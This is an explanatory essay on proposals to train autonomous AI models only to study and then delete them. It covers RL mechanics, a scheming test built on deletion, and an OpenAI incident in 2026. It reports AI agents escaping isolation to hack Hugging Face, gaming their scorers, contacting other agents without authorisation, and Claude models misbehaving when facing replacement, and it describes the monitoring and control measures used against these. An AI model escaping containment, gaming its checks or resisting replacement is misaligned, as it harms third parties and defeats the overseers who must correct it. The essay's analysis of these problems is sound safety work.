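# Training autonomous AI models only to study and delete them: what deletion leaves behind

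## The proposal to train, study and delete, and the objection

Train, study and delete is a proposed compromise over the most autonomous kind of AI model. A developer would train a frontier model to pursue goals on its own, keep it inside the laboratory, study its behavior, and then delete it. The proposal appeals to people who think such models are dangerous to have around but that someone needs to understand them.

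The objection is that deleting a model does not remove the developer's ability to make another. The developer still has the training method, the data, the practice tasks and staff who remember how they trained it, and any of these can reach a laboratory that has not promised to delete its models. No developer has publicly adopted the proposal as policy, so the evidence on both sides comes from cases that only partly resemble it.

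### What the developer would delete

A large language model consists mostly of weights, billions of learned numbers that determine how the model continues a piece of text. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without knowing how it was made. Training changes the weights gradually, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. A research checkpoint is one that a lab makes to study internally and never releases.

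Agentic training teaches a model to pursue a goal over many steps with tools. It mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Suppose a billing program crashes whenever it adds one month to January 31, because February 31 does not exist. The developer puts the program on an isolated computer with a description of the fault and a set of automatic tests. This setup is an environment, a simulated workplace in which a model acts and receives a score. The model reads the description, searches for the function that handles dates, changes two lines and runs the program, which now crashes only in leap years. It edits the code again and submits its patch. The record of the model's written reasoning, its commands and their output is called a trajectory. The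 tests then run, and the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

One attempt teaches very little, so the model makes many. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a technical report on an Nvidia model, describes batches of 16 tasks with 64 attempts at each, which makes 1,024 trajectories, and the software computes every reward without a human grader. Say that 16 of the 64 attempts at the billing fault pass. The average reward is then 0.25. A common scheme scores each attempt against that average, so a pass counts +0.75 and a failure −0.25, and changes the weights in proportion to

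Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(τᵢ)

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, r̄ is the average, and p(τᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to its own steps in trajectory τᵢ. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that probability most. So the update makes the successful trajectories more likely and the failed ones less likely, and the next batch starts from slightly different weights. If all 64 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the task teaches nothing. Picking tasks of the right difficulty is therefore part of the craft.

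Nobody in this loop had to specify what a good repair looks like, because the training signal came from tests, which can also be used to train the next model. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), reinforcement learning suits software work because a correct trajectory is hard to define, while a passing test suite is easy to measure. However, a single score at the end gives little information about which step mattered. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by returning the environment to an earlier state, trying a different action there and comparing the final results. This method needs environments that can be restored reliably and with little compute, and that engineering remains after any model trained with it is deleted.

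Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder across 20,000 environments running in parallel, according to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). When a run like that ends, the lab has the model's weight file and everything used to produce it, and the proposal is to delete the weight file.

### The case for a short-lived model

The proposal stems from a wish for AI that is skilled but not autonomous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, described such a system, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and attach probabilities to its answers without pursuing goals in it. A formal follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), argues that the right training can keep such a predictor from becoming an agent, though its guarantees do not stop anyone from building the predictor into one.

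Large companies are building agents. If such agents are going to exist anyway, someone should find out how they behave, and a research checkpoint would make this possible without adding a lasting agent to the world.

Findings from small models can be misleading about larger ones, even though small models are cheaper and safer to study. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which gathers findings on how misbehaviour changes with model size, reports that alignment training lowered the performance of models below about 10 billion weights but improved it at 13 and 52 billion. A lab that tested only the small models would have wrongly expected alignment training to lower performance in the larger ones. Larger models also need fewer examples before a "many-shot" jailbreak (an attack that fills the prompt with examples of the forbidden behaviour) works on them, and susceptibility to poisoned training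 data increases with size between 1.5 and 72 billion weights.

The same collection also has contrary results. One group found no correlation between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families of 7 to 70 billion weights, and a model with 6.9 billion weights over-optimised its training objective less than one with 1 billion did. Bengio and colleagues state that current systems tend to become more prone to misalignment and deception with more training compute, which looks too general given these results. But the proposal only needs large models to be hard to predict from small ones, even if they are no worse, and the mixed trends support this fairly well. The results don't establish that some behaviour appears only in large autonomous models, because they come from models well short of the frontier, so that part of the case remains a reasonable guess.

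The argument from theft is stronger. A weight file is the only artifact a thief can use immediately, whereas a stolen method still requires a training run. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, add that unreleased models are the most tempting target, because training runs were then approaching $1 billion and a thief who waits for a public release stays months behind. They also mention an accident in July 2025, when a US government staffer leaked access to at least 52 internal models at the company xAI. Deleting a model rules out any later leak of this kind. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, note that access to weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind a model. Deleting the weights therefore protects a little of the method as well.

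The developer may also be tempted to use the model itself. A company with a powerful model in storage could turn to it after a bad quarter, even without launching a product. Delaney and Acharya point out that a company with a model that speeds up research has every reason to keep it in-house and use it there, where outsiders see least. Deletion takes the choice away from future managers, who may be under more pressure than the people who made the promise.

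### The objection

Set out as premises, the objection runs like this:

1. Deletion removes the weights, provided the developer finds every copy.
2. The weights came out of a training recipe, meaning everything needed to produce a similar model again except computing power. The recipe survives.
3. Studying the model improves the recipe, because the study shows which parts of it worked.
4. Recipes diffuse: they reach other developers by publication, observation, copying, theft or job moves.
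5. Another developer with the recipe, enough computing power and capable engineers can train a similar model.
6. That developer has made no promise to delete it.
7. So the experiment can bring a lasting model of this kind closer, even though the original is gone.

This is an argument against *training* the model, but hardly one against deleting it afterwards, since the recipe remains even if the lab keeps the weights, and then there is also a file to steal. A defender of the proposal can accept all of this and still think the knowledge is worth it. The disagreement is over how much the experiment speeds up other developers, compared with what they would have managed by themselves.

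Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen recipe has value only for an actor with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, although a poorer thief might sell it to a richer one. Limits on chips can restrict access to that compute for a while, but in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) concludes that export controls and similar tools may delay the spread of AI without containing it permanently. The RAND study also cites an estimate that, in language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the same performance needs about an eighth of the compute two years later.

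The other is what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call shelf life, which includes the time before somebody else independently finds the same technique. Some techniques give an advantage for weeks and others for years. A leak matters a great deal if rivals were years from discovering the method, but if they were about to discover it anyway, the experiment gives away almost nothing and the objection is much weaker. The objection is therefore strongest for the most original training methods, which are probably also the ones a lab would most want to study in a model it intends to delete.

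### What survives deletion

The billing fault makes the residues easy to list.

- The written method and the code. This is the software that launches the 64 attempts, scores them and updates the weights, along with its settings and the documents that explain it. A training recipe exists as code, as documentation and in its developers' heads all at once, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe, so a thief can go for whichever is least guarded.
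- The data pipeline, which finds real faults in real programs, throws out the broken examples and turns the rest into tasks.
- The environments themselves, with their tests. They work for any model that can read the task.
- The trajectories. A successful repair, written out step by step, can train another model by plain imitation. Training one model on the outputs of another is distillation, and it needs no access to the teacher's weights once the outputs exist.
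- Derived models: anything that the lab distilled from the checkpoint, or trained further from a copy of it. Deleting the parent leaves them as they were.
- Staff knowledge. Engineers remember which settings failed and how hard the tasks had to be. They also know *that it worked*, which fits into one sentence and tells a rival that the road is not a dead end.

A lab could delete the trajectories as well as the weights, and perhaps the environments too, though this would somewhat hinder its other work. But it cannot erase what its staff learned, and it trained the model to get the findings, so the more thoroughly it deletes, the less it gains from having trained the model.

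OpenAI carried out something like the first half of the proposal in 2025. Before publishing the weights of its model gpt-oss, it trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see the worst an attacker could do after release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Overall, the copies performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already rated below its "High" risk level, and this result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI withheld the weights of the dangerous copies, a weaker step than deleting them.

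Even if OpenAI had destroyed the copies the same day, much would have remained. The company uses the same reinforcement learning software for its other reasoning models. The training data included laboratory protocols into which o3 had deliberately introduced errors for the copies to find. The hacking environments came from public competitions. The staff had also learned that rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals down to nearly 0% with little harm to general ability, and that letting several copies vote on an answer did not help in biology. These findings were the most portable part of what remained, and Wallace and colleagues chose to publish them in a safety paper. They acknowledged that the procedure could inform attackers, but judged that a high-level account was worth publishing for the sake of transparency.

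### Who has argued for either side

The closest match to the proposal in online discussion is a forum suggestion to fork a model during training, train one copy intensively in a dangerous skill, and discard that copy while the other continues. In *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion*, the blogger guive describes a similar idea more fully and credits it to a short post by Matthew Barnett. The developer trains a model, tells it that it will be deleted, allows some study, and then actually deletes the weights. In this version, the deletion serves as a test for a "schemer", a model that games its training to gain power later for goals its developers never intended. Such a model has a reason to escape or bargain before it is deleted.

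guive puts numbers on it. Start with a 10% chance that the next large model is a schemer, a 55% chance that a schemer tries to escape and a 5% chance that an innocent model does. The odds of 1 to 9 are multiplied by 11 after an escape attempt, which brings the probability of scheming to about 55%. Quiet acceptance moves much less: the probability that the model is innocent rises from 90% to about 96%. The likeliest outcome is therefore also the least informative one. The test is expensive as well, close to a doubling of training costs if each company runs its own, though companies could share one, or copy a model partway through training and delete only the copy.

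This version also raises a difficulty for the compromise. A model that knows it faces deletion has more reason to escape than one that expects to stay in storage, and an escaped copy defeats the purpose of deletion. guive replies that schemers, if they exist, will get trained anyway and will probably find easier ways to escape through public services. The forum post *Future agents shouldn’t care about being undeployed for misbehavior*, by contrast, welcomes OpenAI's decision to keep the weights of a model it withdrew in 2026. The post also says that nearly all internal research checkpoints already run only briefly. Deletion would therefore be the new part of the proposal.

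The deletion test itself includes a version of the objection. In it, guive concedes that a schemer might accept deletion if its goals came mainly from its architecture, settings and training data, because those survive and could give a later model the same goals. Elsewhere the objection has to be assembled from security research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues supply most of its premises but take no position on which methods a lab should keep secret. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) warned that intruders and insiders can steal algorithmic secrets and training datasets as well as models, and urged protection for the full pipeline. Delaney and Acharya recount a 2023 break-in that fits this warning. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company designs its models, and deleting a checkpoint would not have prevented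 this.

Among developers, Anthropic came closest to a rule. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company promised to delete a model's weights if the model needed stronger security than the company could provide, even with stopgaps such as an isolated network. Anthropic expected to use this emergency measure rarely, and it did not concern research checkpoints. But the company also promised not to train any model of comparable or greater capability until the security was in place, so for this one company, deleting the weights would also have meant giving up the capability until then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains neither promise. The company attributes its change of approach to a collective action problem: the overall risk depends on several developers, and if one pauses while others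 continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

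## OpenAI's internal research model of 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI started reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release. One of them, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls Internal Model 1 (IM1), is the closest real case to the research checkpoint in the proposal. An OpenAI technical report describes IM1 as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the company sells. A small number of staff used IM1 for internal research.

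OpenAI trained the model for capabilities including persistence and collaboration among agents. A persistent model keeps working after its first approach fails. An agent here is one running instance of the model with its own task. Hundreds of agents can run on the same weights, and collaboration lets one agent hand part of its work to others. Given the billing fault described earlier, a persistent agent would try a fifth repair after four had failed, and a collaborative one might ask another agent to test the leap years. Both capabilities make a model more useful for ordinary work.

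In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, AI agents got out of their isolated computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on IM1 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The earliest of the training runs was then about two months old. IM1 did its damage while it was still new, so a plan to delete it in, say, August would have come too late. OpenAI had never released the model, but that didn't prevent the damage either. Until a lab deletes a research checkpoint, it has to rely on containment, and it has to contain a model whose abilities it is still discovering. A defender of the proposal can fairly reply that IM1 got past one particular set of controls, which OpenAI has since strengthened, but this reply makes deletion a secondary safeguard.

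### Finding the whole family

OpenAI took more than a week to withdraw the model. The technical report gives these dates:

- **20 July.** OpenAI stopped the hacking tests then in progress and began to disable them across its research systems.
- **23 July.** Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of internal research models, and the company had locked the corresponding weights.
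- **25 July.** OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running a trained model to get its output) for IM1, and did the same for derivative models.
- **29 July.** The company shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little traffic and which the earlier search had missed.

OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from where researchers had used them, and began "rekeying" them. The report gives no dates for these steps.

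Deletion works only if the developer finds every copy, and IM1 shows that this takes effort. Researchers copy a checkpoint to start an experiment, the machines that run tests need their own copies, and some experiments produce new models. OpenAI does not define "derivative", so it is unclear whether it counted models distilled from IM1.

If OpenAI had ordered the family's deletion on 23 July instead of locking it, the order would have missed a working checkpoint for six days, and anybody with access could have kept running it. The checkpoint probably went unnoticed for that long because it was rarely used. Usage records quickly reveal a busy model, take longer to reveal a rarely used one, and never reveal a file that nobody runs. To find such a file, a lab needs a record of every copy from the first day of training, and it has to commit to keeping that record before it promises to delete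 a model.

The lab also has to decide which models belong to the family. If staff stop a derivative model that turns out to be harmless, they can start it again. Deleting one is final and may destroy months of unrelated work. A lab that has promised deletion therefore has more reason to leave out doubtful cases than one that has only promised to lock the weights. OpenAI included derivatives within two days of the first lockdown. It is hard to say whether it would have been as thorough if that had meant deleting every file on the list.

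### Encrypted and kept

OpenAI describes the result as a quarantine of IM1's weights. Rekeying usually means replacing the keys that unlock encrypted data, which implies that the company kept the weights encrypted, although it never uses the word "encrypted" in its account of the withdrawal.

How much a new key helps depends on which key it replaces. Storage systems often encrypt a large file with one key and then encrypt that key with a second. Replacing only the second key is quick because the large file does not change, but someone who copied the first key earlier can still open the file. If the whole file is encrypted again with a new first key, the old key no longer opens the stored copy. Neither step affects decrypted copies saved elsewhere, which is why OpenAI also had to remove the checkpoints from their original locations. The company does not say which kind of rekeying it began.

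Encryption also makes the difference between keeping a model and deleting it smaller than it seems. If a lab destroys every copy of the key, nobody can run the model, even though the encrypted file is still on the disk. In a common encryption scheme the key is 32 bytes long, while the weights of a frontier model fill a large storage system. So the practical difference between OpenAI's choice and the proposal is that someone at OpenAI can presumably still get the key.

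That difference matters for both main reasons to delete a model. A thief now needs the file and the key, which is much harder than copying a file from a research server but still possible for an insider with access to both. The temptation to use the model again also remains. According to the technical report, OpenAI decides whether to re-enable models one workload at a time, with monitoring, review, and restrictions on their environment, network access and prompts. This policy leaves open whether IM1 will be used again. Deletion would have ruled that out, but now the decision depends on whoever runs the review.

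### Why a lab might want the weights

The most practical reason to keep such models is to find out what went wrong, but much of OpenAI's investigation used records of the model and did not need the model itself. The company reviewed trajectories from training and testing and found that elaborate cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to IM1. Agents searched for hidden files or for the code that scored them, and they probed the limits of their tools. Unauthorised contact between agents also increased. OpenAI then ran its current monitoring software on the records and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

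METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, also examined more than a thousand transcripts later for an independent report. All of this work would still have been possible if OpenAI had deleted IM1 on the day it was withdrawn but kept the transcripts.

Other questions can be answered only by running the model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the computers around it, and found that the rate of attacks can fall more than a hundredfold when the model is given the ordinary ChatGPT product's instructions and software. Saved transcripts could not have provided that figure, because it depends on what a model does in new conditions. OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested, so the result doesn't prove that anyone needed IM1's weights, but this kind of experiment can't be run on a deleted model. Researchers also need the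 weights to look for the cause of a behaviour inside the network.

This is a reason to delay deletion more than to store the weights permanently. A lab could lock the weights, finish its experiments and then destroy the key. But investigations have no natural end. OpenAI published its main findings on 26 August, about a month after the withdrawal, and by then other people had made claims on the evidence.

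Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (2026) describes a letter from early August in which 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve documents and warned of sanctions if it failed to. A court would have to decide whether a file of weights counts as a record, but if OpenAI had erased the model at the center of a possible lawsuit, it would have had to explain why. A promise to delete research checkpoints quickly would need an exception for legal claims, which would apply in exactly the cases where a model had done something alarming.

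Outsiders also may not get to read the records, even if the developer keeps them. US congressman Greg Casar complained in a follow-up letter that OpenAI had failed to release the logs he asked for. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. These are one side's claims in a dispute, but they matter to the case for studying dangerous models, which assumes that people other than the developer learn from the study.

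Anthropic has given a different reason to preserve weights. In November 2025 it promised to keep those of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One of its concerns was that Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement. The same incentive complicates guive's deletion test. With so few users, IM1 might well fall outside such a promise, and OpenAI's findings give the argument little support. OpenAI traces the behavior mainly to agents trying to cheat on their assigned tasks and reports no attempt to avoid deletion, so a guarantee of preservation would probably not have changed what they did.

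### What deletion would have left

Since OpenAI kept the weights, the test for the objection is hypothetical: what would have remained if it had destroyed them in July?

Deleting IM1 would have left its training environments in place, and they were part of the problem. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the rising cheating, which may have contributed to IM1's later conduct. Under the update rule given earlier, an attempt that passes the tests by cheating scores above average, just as an honest pass does, so the next batch contains more cheating. Because the fault lies in the environment and its scoring, another model trained there could pick up the same habit even if IM1 were deleted. guive conceded a similar point about schemers. This case is milder because it involves a habit of cheating rather than a secret plan, but here the developer has examined the records and found a likely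 source.

OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised contact between agents began as a side effect of training them to work together. If that is right, the same part of the training produced both the useful skill and the dangerous one. A lab that wants its agents to share work would have to keep that part and find a way to correct it.

ExploitGym, the hacking test in use at the time of the incident, would also have survived. OpenAI disabled it internally, but its code and a paper about it are public, so other developers can set it up. OpenAI had also learned that 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22%, had never received a correct answer from any of its models before the incident. These unsolved tasks contributed a good deal to the misconduct, because the agents rarely gave up. Any persistent model that is given a task it cannot solve and no acceptable way to stop may start looking for unacceptable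 ones.

Some of what came out of the case is protective. OpenAI is building environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions, and extending its use of graders that reward an agent for stopping safely when a task is broken. It can use all of this on later models without IM1's weights. These corrections also survive deletion, and they are the main reason for running the experiment, so the objection is wrong to treat everything that survives as a danger.

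Staff knowledge is harder to trace. A small number of people had used the model before July. After the incident, OpenAI's security and alignment staff studied its behaviour, as did outside investigators and advisers from the security company CrowdStrike, and OpenAI then published an account. More people learned about IM1 because of its withdrawal than through its use. The published account mostly described the model's behaviour and what OpenAI had trained it to do, with much less about how. A rival can learn from it that persistence and teamwork at this scale produce agents able to break into well-defended systems, but would still have to work out the data, the settings and most of the environments.

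OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If so, IM1's recipe will not stay valuable for long, which weakens the objection, and deleting the weights would have kept this kind of ability out of circulation only briefly. OpenAI has some interest in this forecast, because it makes the incident look like an industry-wide problem and not just OpenAI's. The forecast is still plausible, because the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly.

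### The connection to Astra

There is little evidence that Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing for release that summer, inherited anything directly from IM1. The technical report links an unreleased model to Astra's family, but that model is not IM1, and its post-training (the stage after initial training on text, in which developers shape much of a model's behaviour) also differed from Astra's. OpenAI does not say that IM1 and Astra share weights, environments or methods. It does say that it was already building many of its advances in alignment training into its next generation of models. The documented inheritance is therefore safety work, some of it refined in response to the incident.

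It would be natural for OpenAI to have reused its reinforcement learning software across IM1 and other models, as it did with gpt-oss, but this is a guess and the argument doesn't need it. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. A model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This was less than six weeks after OpenAI locked IM1's family. Whatever the two models have in common, OpenAI still had a model that could hack on its own after it took IM1 out of use.

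### The failures that existing tests had missed

The best support for training such models at all comes from another OpenAI account, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. It describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. OpenAI does not identify this model as IM1, and the two may be different. The company gave a limited group of staff access to the model, saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not caught, and suspended access.

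The failures involved persistence. OpenAI explains that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, whereas this one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its isolated workspace. One example came from an internal run of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark whose aim is to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. This example is more worrying than a hacking test would be because nothing about the task calls for breaking rules.

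The studies of smaller models discussed earlier did not settle whether some behaviour appears only in large autonomous models. This account makes that more credible, because neither OpenAI's tests nor its experience with earlier models, which stopped when they met an obstacle, prepared it for a model that kept going. It is less clear that size was the cause. OpenAI had trained the model for long tasks, and a smaller model with the same training might have behaved similarly, so a lab would want to test that first.

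OpenAI found the failures while staff were using the model, which also complicates the proposal. A research checkpoint kept in strict isolation would meet fewer of the varied situations that come up in real work. More realistic use teaches the lab more, but it also exposes more of the lab's systems to the model. OpenAI also planned to learn from limited use before widening access, so this use was a step toward a product rather than a study that would end in deletion.

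Afterwards, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, improved its alignment training for long tasks and added monitoring. The tests would have remained useful even if OpenAI had deleted the model. But a test that sets up an obstacle and records how a model gets around it is close to being a training environment, and a careless or hostile developer could use it to reward the behaviour OpenAI wanted to detect.

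### Pauses and stricter rules

OpenAI's other response was to slow down training. A pause leaves a lab's training recipe unused for a time, which deletion cannot do because the lab can train another model the following week.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI suspended frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while OpenAI did smaller runs and tested its safeguards. The company also began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that this monitoring takes roughly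 20% of the computing power it uses to run the monitored models.

These pauses were short, and no other developer had to pause too. Anthropic's abandoned emergency rule was stricter as written, but OpenAI actually stopped work, which it says came at great cost and delay to its research.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access during training. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. In May, an internal team had seen early signs of the July trouble, but the warning had not reached the people who later led the response. Detection had improved by September,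 but a fast agent can still do a lot in two and a half hours.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out the newer rules, which divide a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). OpenAI says it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

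OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring for its research models, because it does not yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. 日本時事新聞 lists the reasons for such strict controls during the research stage. Research models have not finished the safety training and review required for release, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Researchers may also use them in much larger groups than customers do. OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. A research checkpoint made under the proposal would remain at this stage until it was deleted.

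A central system called Control Room can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the models, so researchers do not each have to write a stop function. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop producing output. A checkpoint like the one found on 29 July should also be less of a worry, because a forgotten file on OpenAI's servers would need Control Room's permission to run. Control Room cannot stop a copy that has left the company.

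The rule most relevant to a model like IM1 is that OpenAI must test a model before employees can use it outside its isolated environment. The tests assess the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect unsafe actions. Some replay records of employees' sessions with Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. Old trajectories therefore help OpenAI evaluate new models, while other developers have used them as training data. A model that passes the tests can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI treats this access as a large change in risk.

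This kind of review determines whether a model may advance, but doesn't by itself settle what happens to a model that never does. The EconoTimes summary mentions no rule for deleting research checkpoints. OpenAI said in August that it was further controlling access to the weights, which is consistent with what it did with IM1.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, goes furthest towards addressing the recipe. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration and describes its guidelines as early. Such a requirement would apply each time someone wanted to reuse the recipe, even after the lab had locked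 or deleted the previous model. For now, compliance is voluntary for OpenAI, and a rival who obtained the same methods would not have to produce the documentation.

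## DeepSeek-R1: training data produced by temporary checkpoints

OpenAI took IM1 out of use because of what its agents did. Most checkpoints, though, are used only briefly because developers make them as steps towards a product and then move on. Before moving on, developers sometimes use a checkpoint to write the training data for its successor. A lab could do the same with a research checkpoint, delete the weights on schedule, and still keep most of what the model could do.

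R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a well-documented example. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. DeepSeek described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

### R1-Zero and the learning rule

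DeepSeek made R1-Zero from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had learned to continue text from web pages and e-books. It trained V3-Base with reinforcement learning, without first giving the model worked solutions to imitate. Software assigned rewards by simple rules. It compared the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or ran the model's code against tests, and it also rewarded the model for laying out its reasoning and answer in the right format.

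The learning rule was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in this case, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. GRPO converts the reward into an "advantage", which measures how the answer compares with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the task is to add the first 100 odd numbers, and the group's four answers are 10,000, 5,050, 9,801 and 10,100. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43 ≈ −0.58. If two of the four had been right, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to a rare success. The simpler scheme used earlier for the billing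 fault doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

As with the billing fault, the update makes above-average answers more likely, but GRPO limits how far it can go. In full, it maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β·KL

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. For a good answer, the clip stops the objective from increasing once ρᵢ passes 1 + ε. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

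An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so a lab has no second model to keep or delete. DeepSeek has published the rule and the settings, which, like the answer-checking software, exist independently of R1-Zero's weights.

Training took 10,400 steps. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

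### From R1-Zero's answers to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. DeepSeek used the model as a source of examples rather than trying to repair it. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of several thousand problems, and software removed the wrong and unreadable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of the rest in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more of them to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on these examples, training it to reproduce them, and called the new checkpoint Dev1. A round of reinforcement learning turned Dev1 into Dev2.

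Dev2 then produced training data through rejection sampling, in which a model answers each question several times and the developer keeps only the answers that pass a check. Some answers were checked by a rule, and others by DeepSeek's V3 model, which compared them with a reference solution. DeepSeek also removed solutions that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples on writing, factual questions, translation and similar work, partly from data it had already used for V3, bringing the total to 804,745.

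DeepSeek then started again from V3-Base and fine-tuned it on this set to make Dev3. A last round of reinforcement learning produced R1. The scores below are percentages of problems solved. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming contest problems.

| Checkpoint | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9 | 50.0 |
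| Dev1 | V3-Base fine-tuned on the starter set | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on Dev1 | 74.0 | 63.5 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on Dev3 | 79.8 | 65.9 |

The two returns to V3-Base matter most for the deletion proposal. Because of them, R1 does not descend from the weights of R1-Zero or Dev2, and anything it got from those models came as text.

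That text was enough for Dev3 to do about as well as Dev2, the checkpoint that wrote most of its reasoning examples, and slightly better on both tests in the table. The four-point difference on AIME is small, little more than one of the competition's 30 problems, but nothing suggests a loss. One likely reason is that rejection sampling discards the teacher's mistakes, so the student learns from answers that are better than the teacher's usual output. Making the dataset also took little computing time. DeepSeek puts it at 5,000 GPU hours (GPUs are the chips that train these models), out of 147,000 for R1-Zero, the dataset and R1 together.

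Before R1 came out, DeepSeek had already distilled reasoning from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models" into V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It then used V3 to help clean up the starter data for R1. OpenAI had to decide which models counted as derivatives of IM1, and in a pipeline like DeepSeek's, the derivatives could soon include most of a company's models.

### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

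DeepSeek also gave the 800,000 examples to six smaller models from two public families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. It fine-tuned them for two or three passes through the data and used no reinforcement learning. To test whether the examples were necessary, it trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights using reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over five million attempts in total.

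| Training of the 32-billion-weight model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
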